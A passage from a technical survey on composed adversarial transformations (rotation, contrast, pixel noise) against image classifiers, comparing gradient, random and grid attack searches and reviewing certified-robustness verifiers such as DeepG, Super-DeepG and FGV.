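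4. Step. Move each parameter in the direction that raises the loss, by a twentieth of its own interval: 1 degree, 0.03 in contrast and 0.8/255 in noise. Shrink the steps later in the run so that the angle can settle.
5. Project. Clip each parameter to its interval, then return to step 2.
6. Restart. After 100 steps without success, begin again from new random values. Count the image as robust only if every restart fails.

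Separate step sizes matter because a step of 0.03 is large for noise but tiny for an angle in degrees. Jordan and colleagues handle this with Adam, an optimiser that scales each parameter's step according to the recent size of its gradient. They run at least 100 steps and continue until the loss stops changing. Holding the angle at 0 and the contrast at 1 in one restart is worthwhile because the composed attack then includes a plain noise attack.

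### Where gradients do badly

The six steps above are a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack for noise. It does much worse on rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues compared it with simpler searches over rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels. Their gradient attack took 200 steps, each a hundredth of a parameter's range. The worst-of-10 attack draws ten random transformations and keeps the one on which the model does worst. The grid search tries 31 angles with five shifts in each direction, 775 combinations in all. These are the accuracies on CIFAR-10:

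| Training | Unaltered images | One random transformation | Gradient attack | Worst of 10 | Grid of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| Against noise | 80.2% | 58.3% | 33.2% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| With random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 85.9% | 79.9% | 58.9% |

On the ordinary model, 200 gradient steps did no better than a single random transformation. This is odd, because the search starts from a random transformation and should only improve on it, so part of the failure may come from this particular implementation. Ten random guesses did far better with about a fortieth of the computation. In the last row, the gradient attack alone would overstate the model's robust accuracy, putting it at 85.9%, 27 points higher than the grid search does.

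Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many local maxima, most of them low. A gradient attack climbs to the nearest one and stops. The loss for handwritten digits had fewer maxima but also large flat regions, where the attack has no slope to follow. The angles that fool a model often form several intervals with safe angles between them. The loss over noise also has many maxima, but earlier experiments found that they reach similar heights, so it hardly matters which one the attack reaches. Gradient attacks worked better on the model trained against noise, perhaps because that training smooths the loss.

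Random sampling works when a fair share of the transformations fool the model. If that share is f, then k samples include at least one success with probability

$$1-(1-f)^k.$$

At f = 20%, ten samples succeed 89% of the time. At f = 1%, they succeed only 10% of the time, and it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of success. Some images in the study were misclassified at a fifth or more of the grid points, which helps explain why so few samples fooled the model so often. For the model trained with random rotations and shifts, ten samples missed failures on about 21% of the test images, so the transformations that still fooled it were probably rare.

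The grid also skips the transformations between its points. Its angles are 2 degrees apart, which moves the corner of a 32×32 image by about 0.8 pixels per step, and its shifts are 1.5 pixels apart. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) tested whether this is fine enough by raising the number of combinations from 775 to 7,500 in some experiments, and accuracy fell only slightly. It also confirmed that grid search finds more failures than gradient-based search, although five gradient steps were at least as useful as ten random samples for producing training examples.

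At the same 2-degree spacing, the running example needs 11 angles. Contrast changes the image smoothly, so seven factors from 0.7 to 1.3 should be enough, which gives 77 combinations.

The number of images in a grid grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten values for each of five parameters already make 100,000 images per photograph. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material*, compared a grid over hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation with a gradient attack that used ten steps per component and five starting points, or about 250 steps. The gradient attack succeeded more often and took much less time. This is consistent with the results for rotation and shift, because rotations in this comparison went only to 10 degrees, which leaves less room for separate maxima, and ten hue values spread over the full colour wheel leave gaps of 36 degrees or more.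 Grids suit two or three parameters with a jagged loss. With more parameters they become too coarse or too slow, and they are unworkable for noise.

### Transformation first, noise second

A composed set that includes noise and a rotation therefore requires both kinds of search. Rowe and colleagues first find the rotation and shift that hurt the model most without noise, then run PGD on the noise with that transformation fixed. When they evaluate a model, the first stage searches a grid of 12 angles and five shifts along each axis, or 300 combinations. During training, they use the worst of ten random transformations to save time.

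They call this strategy "Worst-on-Worst" and assume that the worst transformation without noise is also the worst one with noise. This assumption can be false. The margin is the correct label's score minus the highest other score, so a negative margin means an error. Suppose a 9-degree rotation lowers the margin from 5 to 1, and noise can then lower it by another 0.8. A 4-degree rotation leaves a margin of 2, but noise on that image can lower it by 2.5. The attack picks 9 degrees and ends with a margin of 0.2, so the image is counted as robust, although 4 degrees with noise would have fooled the model.

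Running PGD at every grid point avoids the assumption. Engstrom and colleagues did this to look for the transformation that works best together with noise, and found that the reductions in accuracy from the transformation and the noise roughly added up. With 20 noise steps per grid point, this search takes 6,000 gradient steps on the grid used by Rowe and colleagues, whose own method takes 20.

A compromise is to carry several transformations into the second stage. In the running example, a program could classify all 77 combinations of angle and contrast, keep the ten with the lowest margins and run 50 noise steps from each. It could then adjust the angle and contrast as well in some small final steps, because gradients are reliable over a fraction of a degree even where they are unreliable over ten degrees.

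### Tuning components in turn and learning their order

Hsiung and colleagues extend the two-stage idea to any number of components. Their component-wise PGD tunes the first component's parameter for ten steps, then passes the resulting image to the next component and repeats the process. The attack stops as soon as the model misclassifies an image. If the whole chain fails, the attack tries another order of components, up to five orders in all.

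In the running example, this attack would choose the angle before applying any contrast change or noise, then the contrast for that angle, then the noise for that angle and contrast. It makes the same kind of assumption as "Worst-on-Worst" for each component except the last. Each search is easier, but early choices are made without accounting for later components.

The order of the components affects how well the search works, so the attack learns it too. Six components have 720 possible orders, and gradient descent can't directly optimize a discrete choice, so the attack replaces the order with a matrix Z that has a row for each place in the sequence and a column for each component. The entry z_ij is the weight of component j in place i. Entries are non-negative, and every row and column sums to 1. A definite order is the special case with a single 1 in each row and column.

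From these weights the attack builds a surrogate image. Starting with the photograph, it applies every component A_j at each place and blends the results:

$$x^{i}=\sum_{j} z_{ij}\,A_j(x^{i-1};\delta_j).$$

Because every weight affects the blend, the loss has a gradient with respect to Z. The attack adds this gradient to Z and exponentiates each entry to make it positive. Sinkhorn normalisation then divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum. After 20 rounds of this, all the sums are close to 1 again.

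Finally the attack converts the weights into an order. Suppose that Z has become:

| Place | Rotation | Contrast | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Second | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, chooses one entry from each row and column with the largest possible total. Here it picks 0.50, 0.35 and 0.55, which gives rotation, contrast, noise. Taking the largest entry in each row would use rotation twice and leave out contrast.

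The surrogate image is the weak point. Blending a rotated photograph with a recoloured one superimposes the two, and the result usually lies outside the threat model, so its gradient is only a rough guide to which order will work. Three components have only six possible orders, so trying them all is simpler than learning which one to use.

### Does the order matter?

Hsiung and colleagues compared learned orders with random ones on CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned two models on their own composed attacks, GAT-f with random orders and GAT-fs with learned ones. All four models in the table use the ResNet-50 architecture, and the figures are robust accuracies.

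| Model | Five components, random order | Five components, learned order | With noise, random order | With noise, learned order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 59.7% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained against ℓ∞ noise | 31.5% | 21.3% | 10.8% | 3.7% |
| GAT-f | 69.9% | 66.0% | 30.0% | 18.8% |
| GAT-fs | 69.9% | 66.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |

Over ten repetitions with different starting values, the learned order gave significantly lower accuracy for every model (p < 0.001).

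The number of attempts may explain part of this. The published pseudocode allows the same number of rounds for random and learned orders, but the description of the experiments mentions five rounds only for order scheduling. If the random attack had only one round, some of its disadvantage comes from fewer tries rather than the choice of order.

Jordan and colleagues found no significant effect of order, though they give no figures. They combined noise only with warps, while Hsiung and colleagues also used four colour changes, but this difference probably doesn't explain the disagreement. The ImageNet results for contrast already suggested that the search was responsible, and the results that Hsiung and colleagues report for brightness are clearer evidence. For a noise-trained model, brightness followed by noise caused errors on 56.5% of the images that the model had originally classified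 correctly, against 50.9% for noise followed by brightness. Both components just add something to the pixel values, so the two orders produce the same images apart from clipping near black and white. Most of the gap must therefore come from the search.

Component-wise tuning would produce such a gap, because noise has thousands of parameters and so benefits most from coming last. In all five pairings, the noise-trained model was more vulnerable when noise came last, by 3.3 to 9.4 points. For GAT-f, the difference ranged from 0.1 points with hue to 6.7 with contrast.

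The effect remained when Hsiung and colleagues tuned the components jointly on CIFAR-10, which suggests that explanation is incomplete. With all six components, a random order fooled the noise-trained model on 57.7% of the images it had classified correctly, and a learned order on 72.0%. But this joint attack was too weak to settle the question. In random order, it fooled the ordinary model on 80.7% of images, although noise alone fools that model on 100%.

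They conclude that joint tuning is generally worse, and suggest that the larger number of variables makes it harder. That seems unlikely to be the main reason, since noise alone has 3,072 variables and the other components add only five. The number of steps is a more likely explanation. Ten steps for each of six components make 60, so if the joint attack took only ten in total, it had a sixth as many. Large steps could also hurt, because each 2.5-degree rotation step moves the corners by almost a pixel and repeatedly misaligns the noise with the picture. Jordan and colleagues ran a joint attack with noise, rotation and shift for at least 100 steps, and it reduced an ordinary model's accuracy to 0.00%.

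Early stopping contributes less. Hsiung and colleagues report that their attack's success rate falls by about 2% when it doesn't stop at the first misclassified image, presumably because tuning the next component can undo a success. An attack that stores every successful image avoids that loss.

The evidence is consistent with component order having a modest effect on the threat model itself and a large effect on searches that tune one component at a time. A fair test would compare joint and component-wise attacks on the same components in fixed orders, giving each attack the same number of gradient steps and attempts.

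### How much composition lowers accuracy

Jordan and colleagues attacked six CIFAR-10 networks within the limits given earlier. The one-step noise attack takes one large gradient step, while the other attacks take many small ones. The columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Trained against | Unaltered | Rotation + shift | One-step noise | Noise | Noise + rotation + shift | Flow | Noise + flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
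| Nothing | 92.40 | 56.02 | 18.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.75 | 0.00 |
| One-step noise | 90.07 | 62.11 | 95.01 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 2.56 | 0.05 |
| Noise | 81.28 | 58.91 | 47.83 | 38.14 | 18.70 | 14.02 | 5.42 |
| Noise + rotation + shift | 83.53 | 70.27 | 47.45 | 34.29 | 28.24 | 16.05 | 4.97 |
| Flow | 83.62 | 71.41 | 18.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 23.90 | 0.07 |
| Noise + flow | 82.07 | 63.98 | 47.06 | 36.71 | 24.82 | 24.30 | 9.74 |

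Adding rotation and shift to the noise attack lowers the noise-trained network's accuracy from 38.14% to 18.70%. Adding flow instead lowers it to 5.42%.

Not all of that drop comes from composition, because an adversary who could choose either attack for each image would also do better than noise alone. The table doesn't give accuracy on this union, but it allows an estimate. If surviving noise and surviving rotation with shift were unrelated, the noise-trained network's union accuracy would be

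$$81.28\% \times \frac{38.14}{81.28}\times\frac{58.91}{81.28} \approx 27.6\%.$$

The true figure is probably higher, since difficult photographs tend to be misclassified under both attacks. The composed attack leaves 18.70% accuracy, so it seems to fool many images that neither attack fools alone. The same estimate for noise and flow is 6.6%, close to the measured 5.42%. The flow attack alone already leaves only 14.02% accuracy, so this column provides much less evidence about the benefit of combining attacks.

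Grid searches give a cleaner example because they don't depend on gradients. On the ordinary network that Engstrom and colleagues tested, accuracy was 24.7% under the worst rotation and 66.2% under the worst shift. If the two kinds of failure were independent, accuracy would be 17.7% against an attacker who could either rotate or shift each image. Accuracy fell to 2.8% when the attacker could do both to the same image.

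Two features of the table's attacks probably make the networks look more robust than they are. Jordan and colleagues used gradients to search for rotations and shifts, but a grid search would probably work better. Their combined attacks also apply noise before the warp, which is the less permissive order.

### Composing algorithms, and transformations for transfer

"Composite attack" can also refer to a sequence of attack algorithms, as in the work by Mao and colleagues described earlier. According to Hsiung and colleagues, that work chooses a sequence for each norm with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. If every algorithm works within the same noise ball, a longer sequence searches that ball better but adds no images to it, so a fall in accuracy means that the previous attack was too weak. When the composed parts are transformations, a fall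 can also mean that the threat model has grown.

Transformations also appear in transfer attacks, where the adversary can't inspect the target model and builds an adversarial example on a substitute. Hsiung and colleagues cite work by Yuan, Zhang and Shan (2022) that uses image transformations to help these examples fool other models. Such an attack typically computes gradients on transformed copies so that the noise doesn't depend on one model's response to one exact alignment. If the adversary then submits the untransformed photograph with noise added, the threat model is still a noise ball, even if the attack used rotations to compute the noise.

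### Signs of a weak search

A composed attack that does worse than one of its components is the clearest sign of an incomplete search, because a complete search of the larger set would always do at least as well. In the table from Jordan and colleagues, adding rotation and shift to noise raised accuracy slightly on two networks, from 0.49% to 0.69% on one and from 0.36% to 0.39% on the other.

The joint attack by Hsiung and colleagues fooled fewer images than noise alone. Against GAT-f, six components in random order fooled 39.7% of the correctly classified images, while PGD on noise alone fooled 48.2%. Their component-wise attack also did worse than noise alone, but by a smaller margin. Hue, saturation and noise together left GAT-f with 39.9% accuracy, while AutoAttack left it with 38.7% using only noise. To save time, the composed attack used ordinary PGD for its noise, which is weaker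 than AutoAttack.

Another warning sign is accuracy that keeps falling as the search gets stronger. This happened when the combined noise and colour attack by Laidlaw and Feizi, described earlier, ran for more steps. Rowe and colleagues kept the grid for rotations and shifts but replaced PGD with Adaptive AutoAttack, a stronger noise attack. For their best CIFAR-10 model, composed accuracy fell from 40.24% to 35.33%, about the same drop as under noise alone (54.00% to 49.45%). For their best model of handwritten digits, accuracy under noise alone fell by only three points, from 95.25% to 92.19%, but composed accuracy fell from 75.38% to 61.74%. A noise search that is nearly good enough on upright digits can therefore be far too weak on rotated and shifted ones. This is probably because more of the rotated and shifted digits lie close to the model's decision boundary, where a slightly better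 search can be enough to fool it.

Accuracy under attack should also never exceed accuracy on unaltered images when the attack can leave the image unchanged. The network trained against one-step noise scored 95.01% under that attack and 90.07% on unaltered images, but many-step noise reduced its accuracy to 0.49%. It had learned to handle the particular images that one large step produces. Similarly, if a gradient attack on an angle does no better than a few random angles, its gradients are not guiding the search.

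These checks require a few extra runs: each component alone, random samples from the parameter box, and the full attack with twice as many steps and restarts. Every image these runs produce belongs to the composed set, so a test image should count as robust only if all the runs fail to fool the model on it. By that rule, GAT-f's accuracy on the set of hue, saturation and noise is at most 38.7%, and it would be lower if the composed attack succeeded on some of the images where AutoAttack failed.

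## Proving robustness with bounds on pixel values

No attack can prove that a model is robust over a range of angles, because the range contains infinitely many angles. Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*, give the example of testing rotations from 0 to 90 degrees in a million steps. A classifier that is right at 30 degrees and at 30.00009 degrees may still be wrong somewhere in between. Trying every case works only for parameters with finitely many values, such as shifts by whole pixels. For angles and contrast factors, a proof has to cover whole intervals.

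### One function for each pixel

Composed transformations suit such proofs because a few parameters control the whole image. If the running example's noise is left out for now, every permitted image depends on just two numbers, the angle and the contrast factor, even though nearly all 3,072 pixel values change. For a fixed photograph, the value of the output pixel at position p is one function of the parameters, written together as κ:

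$$G_p(\kappa) = (P \circ I \circ T^{-1})(p).$$

The inverse warp T⁻¹ finds the source position, I interpolates there, and P changes the contrast and brightness. T can combine several warps, so adding a shear or a shift adds a parameter to κ, but each pixel still has one function. The graph of G against the angle has kinks where the source position moves from one group of four pixels to the next.

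A network verifier is a program that takes a set of images and computes a lower bound on the classifier's margin. If the bound is positive, every image in the set keeps its label. Most verifiers need a set with simple limits on each pixel, and the curves G don't have that form. The main methods in this section therefore first enclose the curves in simple bounds, then pass the enclosure to a verifier. The enclosure must contain every permitted image, or the proof is invalid. It should contain little else, because the verifier must also prove the label for any extra images.

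The simplest enclosure gives each pixel an interval. Linear bounds keep more information because they express each pixel's limits as functions of the transformation parameters. Suppose two neighbouring pixels both have the value 0.5 + 0.1t, where the parameter t lies between −1 and 1. Their difference is always zero. A verifier given only the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 for each pixel has to allow a difference of up to 0.2, while one given both values as functions of t can cancel them. This matters because the first layers of an image classifier often compute differences between neighbouring pixels to detect edges.

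### Bounding one operation at a time

One way to get an enclosure is to bound each operation in turn and pass the bounds to the next. Mohapatra and colleagues' system, Semantify-NN, adds layers that perform the transformation in front of the classifier. The enlarged network takes the transformation's parameters as input, so a verifier designed for noise can analyse it directly.

Colour changes suit this approach because straight pieces describe many of them exactly. The ReLU function, a standard part of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. A contrast and brightness change with clipping needs two of them:

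$$\mathrm{clip}(cx+b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(cx+b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(cx+b-1).$$

Hue works similarly, and four ReLUs reproduce the hue-dependent part of the red channel. On a colour wheel scaled from 0 to 6, this part stays at 1 until position 1, falls to 0 by position 2, stays at 0 until position 4 and rises back to 1 by position 5.

A colour change can also be converted into a bound on pixel noise. Semantify-NN certified parameter ranges 100 to 1,000 times as large as those certified this way, and splitting the ranges into smaller pieces enlarged the certified ranges by a further 100 to 300%. The continuous transformations that Mohapatra and colleagues describe have one parameter each, except for brightness with contrast.

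Rotation is harder because it involves sines, cosines and products, and each needs its own approximation. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) uses plain intervals for all of them. Its Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) merges the warps into one map and computes an interval for each source coordinate, then for each interpolation weight, and finally for each pixel value. The coordinates and weights don't depend on the picture, so FGV computes their intervals once for a whole batch of images, in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU). FGV was between 60 and 42,600 times faster than earlier geometric verifiers, fast enough to run during training.

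Plain interval arithmetic is fast but imprecise, because it bounds each quantity separately and ignores how the quantities depend on each other. Suppose every pixel in a row has the value 0.8, and the sampling position lies up to 0.2 pixels past one of them. The two interpolation weights always sum to 1, so the result is 0.8. Plain interval arithmetic gives one weight a range of 0.8 to 1 and the other a range of 0 to 0.2, so it allows any result from 0.64 to 0.96.

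Bounding the source coordinates separately causes the same problem. For an output pixel 12 pixels right of the centre and 12 above it, a one-degree rotation moves the source position about 0.21 pixels right and 0.21 down. If brightness rises by 0.3 per pixel both to the right and upwards, the effects of the two movements nearly cancel, and the pixel changes by only 0.001. Separate intervals ignore this cancellation and allow a range of 0.127, four times the noise bound.

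Narrower parameter intervals reduce this slack, so FGV uses very many of them. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) divided rotations of up to 10 degrees either way into 100,000 intervals of 0.0002 degrees. With these intervals, FGV certified 63.2% of the test images on a CIFAR-10 network trained specifically for FGV, taking about a second per image. On a network without that training, it certified 23% with intervals of 0.00002 degrees, taking 44 seconds per image. Intervals a tenth of that width raised the time to 443 seconds per image and did not increase the percentage certified.

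That plateau is odd because, in exact arithmetic, narrow enough pieces would certify every image whose margin stays above zero. Rounding may be the cause, since 0.000002 degrees is 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ radians, which is smaller than the gap between neighboring 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1.

### Bounding the whole composition at once

Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, avoid this accumulation by treating G as a single function. Their system, DeepG, computes linear bounds for any composition of rotation, shift, scaling, shear, contrast and brightness. It evaluates the composition exactly at chosen parameters, so slack from the individual operations doesn't build up in the bounds. It computes the lower bounds as follows, and the upper bounds analogously.

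1. Split the parameter box into cells.
2. Sample parameter settings from a cell and compute the pixel's exact value at each.
3. Among all lines that lie on or below every sampled value, choose the one with the smallest average gap. With several parameters the line becomes a plane.
4. Lower the line far enough that it also holds between the samples.
5. Pass the bounds for all pixels to a verifier. The image counts as certified only if the proof succeeds in every cell.

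Balunovic and colleagues illustrate the middle steps with one pixel of a handwritten digit that is rotated by up to 45 degrees. At angles φ of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's values are 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The best line below these points is 1.07 − 0.90φ, which passes through the first and the last. The correction lowers it to 0.97 − 0.90φ.

The correction uses a Lipschitz constant, which is a limit on how fast a function can change. The function in question is the gap between the pixel's value and the line. If its slope never exceeds L, then within a piece of width w the gap differs from its value at the midpoint by at most Lw/2. Dividing an interval of width W into N equal pieces therefore gives a margin of error of

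$$\frac{L\,W}{2N}.$$

If the slope limit is 0.2 per degree and a 1-degree interval is split into 10 pieces, the margin is 0.2 × 1/20 = 0.01. If the smallest gap at the ten midpoints is 0.003, the gap could be as low as −0.007 between them, so DeepG has to lower the line by 0.007. With 100 pieces, the margin would be 0.001, and if the smallest gap were still 0.003, the line could stay where it is.

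DeepG repeatedly splits the piece that could contain the largest violation, rather than using equal pieces, and stops once the remaining uncertainty is below a chosen tolerance. It finds the slope limit by applying interval arithmetic to the derivative of G, with the usual slack. An overestimated slope only means that DeepG needs more pieces to reach the same tolerance, while in FGV the slack directly loosens the pixel bounds.

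### What DeepG certified

These are DeepG's results on compositions. The percentages are out of the images that the network classifies correctly without any transformation. The random attack tries 100 transformed versions of each image.

| Images | Limits, each in both directions | Fooled by random attack | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 34.0% |
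| Digits | shear 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 72.0% |
| Clothing | rotation 10°, contrast 2%, brightness 0.01 | 3.6% | 0.0% | 71.4% |
| Clothing | scaling 3%, rotation 3°, shear 2% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | rotation 2°, shear 2% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 54.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | scaling 1%, rotation 1°, contrast 1%, brightness 0.001 | 3.8% | 0.0% | 54.4% |

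Interval bounds certify almost nothing here, although they certify 28.4% of images on a plain CIFAR-10 rotation of up to 10 degrees, where DeepG certifies 87.8%. A fairer comparison uses linear bounds for the step-by-step method too. Balunovic and colleagues tested such a version on single transformations, and it certified 14% of images under small shifts, 23% under scaling and 12% under shear. DeepG certified 90%, 75% and 38%, so much of its advantage comes from treating the transformation as one function.

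The certified compositions are very small, though. A brightness change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one grey level, and a 1-degree rotation moves the corner of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.3 pixels along each axis. The running example allows ten times that rotation and thirty times the certified contrast change. The CIFAR-10 networks are also weak by current standards. The one in the fifth row classifies 68.5% of unmodified images correctly, and 54.2% of those are certified, so it is certifiably correct on about 37% of all images. Each test started from only 100 images, so the 54.2% is uncertain by roughly 12 points either way.

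More computation tightens the bounds, but the gains soon shrink. For digits under a rotation of up to 2 degrees combined with 5% scaling, DeepG certified 54.8% of images with 100 samples and a tolerance of 0.1. Reducing the tolerance to 0.01 raised that to 96.5% and took a tenth of a second longer. With 10,000 samples and a tolerance of 0.00001, DeepG reached 98.2%, but computing the bounds took 46.1 seconds instead of 1.2.

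For larger networks, the verifier accounts for most of the running time. On a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons and rotations of up to 2 degrees, DeepG's bounds let the verifier prove robustness for 91.1% of the correctly classified images, compared with 1.3% for interval bounds. Computing the bounds took about 25 seconds per image, and running the verifier took 528 seconds.

### Tighter bounds and faster bounds

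A straight line fits a curve poorly when the curve rises and then falls, as a pixel's value does when a bright line passes over it. Batten and colleagues therefore use several lines on each side:

$$\max_j\,(\underline w_j^{\top}\kappa+\underline b_j)\ \le\ G_p(\kappa)\ \le\ \min_j\,(\overline w_j^{\top}\kappa+\overline b_j).$$

They divide the parameter range into one part per line, two in their experiments, and fit each line as closely as possible within its own part. Every line must still bound the pixel values at all samples across the whole range, and a Lipschitz correction like DeepG's makes the bounds valid between samples. The enclosure is convex, as verifiers require, and one call to the verifier covers the full range.

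The extra line matters most when the range is wide. With a single range of rotations up to 10 degrees, the share of images certified for a small digit network rose from 20% to 48%. The extra line helped much less on DeepG's CIFAR-10 composition of rotation and shear, which Batten and colleagues divided into four cells. Certification rose from 54.2% to 66.0%, but single lines with the same new verifier already reached 65.0%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the verifier, which solves the network's constraints more exactly than DeepG's does, and from adding the constraint that pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

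Cohen and colleagues' Super-DeepG keeps DeepG's single lines but computes them much faster. DeepG calls a general optimisation program for every pixel. Super-DeepG instead uses the fact that the best line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise raising it slightly would improve it. A formula gives the best line through each sample, so the program tries them all and keeps the best. Super-DeepG also replaces DeepG's repeated splitting with a fixed number of equal pieces, so a GPU can process all pixels and pieces together.

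DeepG and Super-DeepG both certified 65% of the CIFAR-10 test images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, in 1-degree intervals. DeepG took 2,389.70 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 7.58. Using 10 samples per interval instead of 1,000 cut Super-DeepG's time to 1.90 seconds without changing the share certified. DeepG ran on a CPU and Super-DeepG on a GPU, so the 315-fold speedup reflects both better mathematics and different hardware. The 65% is a share of all test images, including those the network misclassifies without any rotation. Among the 74% of images that the network classifies correctly, the certified share is 87.8%, the same as DeepG originally reported.

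Super-DeepG's experiments cover rotation, scaling, shear and shift one type at a time. The shift tests vary two parameters, one for each direction. Cohen and colleagues say the same mathematical framework covers compositions, and they give formulas for any number of parameters, but they don't test compositions of different types.

A comparison between Super-DeepG and the method of Batten and colleagues suggests when tighter bounds are worthwhile. For digits rotated by up to 30 degrees in 6-degree intervals, the method of Batten and colleagues, which uses extra lines to tighten the bounds, certified 91% of images, and Super-DeepG certified 86%. With 1-degree intervals, Super-DeepG certified 98% and took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with the 28.3 seconds that Batten and colleagues had reported. When a transformation has one parameter, narrow intervals take so little computation that they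 work better than tighter bounds, but the reverse may well be true with four parameters.

### Camera motion and several moving objects

The same machinery works for warps that aren't affine. When a camera turns sideways, a flat traffic sign changes perspective, so its far side shrinks relative to its near side. The map between two views of a flat surface is called a homography. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, derive each pixel's source position from the camera's movement. For a sideways turn by an angle ψ, a pixel at horizontal distance a from the optical centre takes its value from the distance

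$$a' = f\,\frac{f\sin\psi + a\cos\psi}{f\cos\psi - a\sin\psi},$$

where f is the focal length in pixels. The division creates the perspective effect, and it also threatens the proof. Where the denominator reaches zero, the source position jumps and no slope limit exists. In their experiments this happened only at turns of 72 degrees or more, far beyond the ranges they tested. They could therefore adapt the bounds of Batten and colleagues, again with several lines on each side.

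The general formula combines three rotations and three movements of the camera in one matrix, but the experiments vary only one of the six at a time. On CIFAR-10, the proof succeeded for 69% of images when the camera rolled by up to 5 degrees, which rotates the picture. It succeeded for 10% when the camera tilted up or down by the same amount and for 7% when it turned sideways. When the camera turned sideways in images of digits, the proof succeeded for 76% at 1 degree, 25% at 5 degrees and none at 10. Durand and colleagues also tested a classifier, not trained for robustness, that reports whether a runway is visible from an aircraft. They certified 16% of its test images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree.

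All these methods transform the whole image, but in a real scene one object may turn while another slides. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, give each object its own transformation. Their hardest test is Acrobot, a simulated pair of linked arms that a neural network controls from images. The first arm rotates about a fixed point. The second rotates by its own angle and then shifts to the new position of the first arm's end, so its motion is a composition of rotation and translation.

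Each object has a mask α, which is 1 where the object covers the background and 0 elsewhere. Estornell and colleagues use DeepG to bound the object's colours Y and its mask separately, then combine them with the background B:

$$\alpha Y + (1-\alpha)B.$$

The product of two linear bounds isn't linear, so they bound this blending step with an ordinary verifier, which gives one pair of bounds for each pixel of the full scene. They pass these through the controller to bound its action, and through the equations of motion to bound the arms' next positions. Repeating the cycle gives a region that must contain every state the system can reach.

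For Acrobot, bounding a 100×100 image took 26.2 seconds. The regions stayed informative for several time steps but grew looser with each one, especially for the second arm. The method also needs a scene that divides cleanly into objects and a model of how the system moves, so it suits simulators better than real-world cameras.

### The cost of more parameters

Splitting works well for one parameter because 20 intervals of 1 degree cover the whole rotation range. The number of cells multiplies with each further parameter. If three more parameters each need 10 intervals, the total is

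$$20\times10\times10\times10 = 20{,}000\ \text{cells}.$$

In the CIFAR-10 comparison with 1-degree intervals, Super-DeepG's faster setting took about 0.095 seconds per interval. For each image, 20,000 cells would take 32 minutes at that speed and nearly four weeks at DeepG's speed in the same comparison. Both estimates are optimistic, because a cell with four parameters also takes longer than a cell with one.

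Some of that extra computation comes from the Lipschitz correction, which splits each cell again. With several parameters, the margin of error is the sum of the terms LW/2N, one for each parameter. Super-DeepG divides every parameter's interval into N equal pieces, so d parameters need N^d evaluations per pixel. In one of its digit tests N was 250, and at that value four parameters would require almost four billion evaluations per pixel.

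Some parameters need fewer than ten intervals. Contrast, the only parameter in the running example besides the angle, is easy to bound. For a fixed angle, a pixel's value before clipping is linear in the contrast factor, so a linear bound has no error. Errors arise only where contrast and rotation interact. Suppose rotation changes a pixel by at most 0.1 from its value at the middle of a 1-degree cell. If the contrast factor varies by the full 0.3 in either direction, the interaction contributes at most 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, about the size of the noise bound. With ten contrast intervals, it contributes at most 0.003. The verifier may still need narrow intervals because its approximations of the network become less accurate as the ranges of pixel values widen.

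A program can also save work by splitting a cell only when the proof fails there. Photographs with a large margin then need few cells, and the computation goes to the difficult ones.

*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) introduces GeoRobust, which treats the transformation and the classifier as one function of the transformation's parameters instead of bounding pixel values. It divides the parameter space into cells, evaluates the network at the centre of each, and keeps dividing the cells that look most likely to contain the worst case. The search doesn't need the Lipschitz constant, which is convenient for large networks. But without a valid upper bound on that constant, a finite number of evaluations can't rule out a worse point between them. Dividing the space also takes a lot of computation when there are many parameters, and pixel noise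 alone would add 3,072.

### Adding pixel noise

Linear bounds can absorb pixel noise without splitting any of its parameters. In the running example noise comes last and acts on each pixel separately. If L(κ) and U(κ) are the lower and upper bounds for a rotated and recoloured pixel, the final value z satisfies

$$L(\kappa)-\tfrac{8}{255}\ \le\ z\ \le\ U(\kappa)+\tfrac{8}{255}.$$

Clipping never reverses the order of two values, so clipping both bounds to the range from 0 to 1 keeps them valid. The clip after the contrast change must come before the widening, and the final clip must come after it. Both clips can go into the network as ReLU layers, as in Semantify-NN.

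The same widening covers noise added before a rotation, since interpolation can't enlarge the noise. If a contrast change follows the noise, the bounds have to widen by up to 10.4/255.

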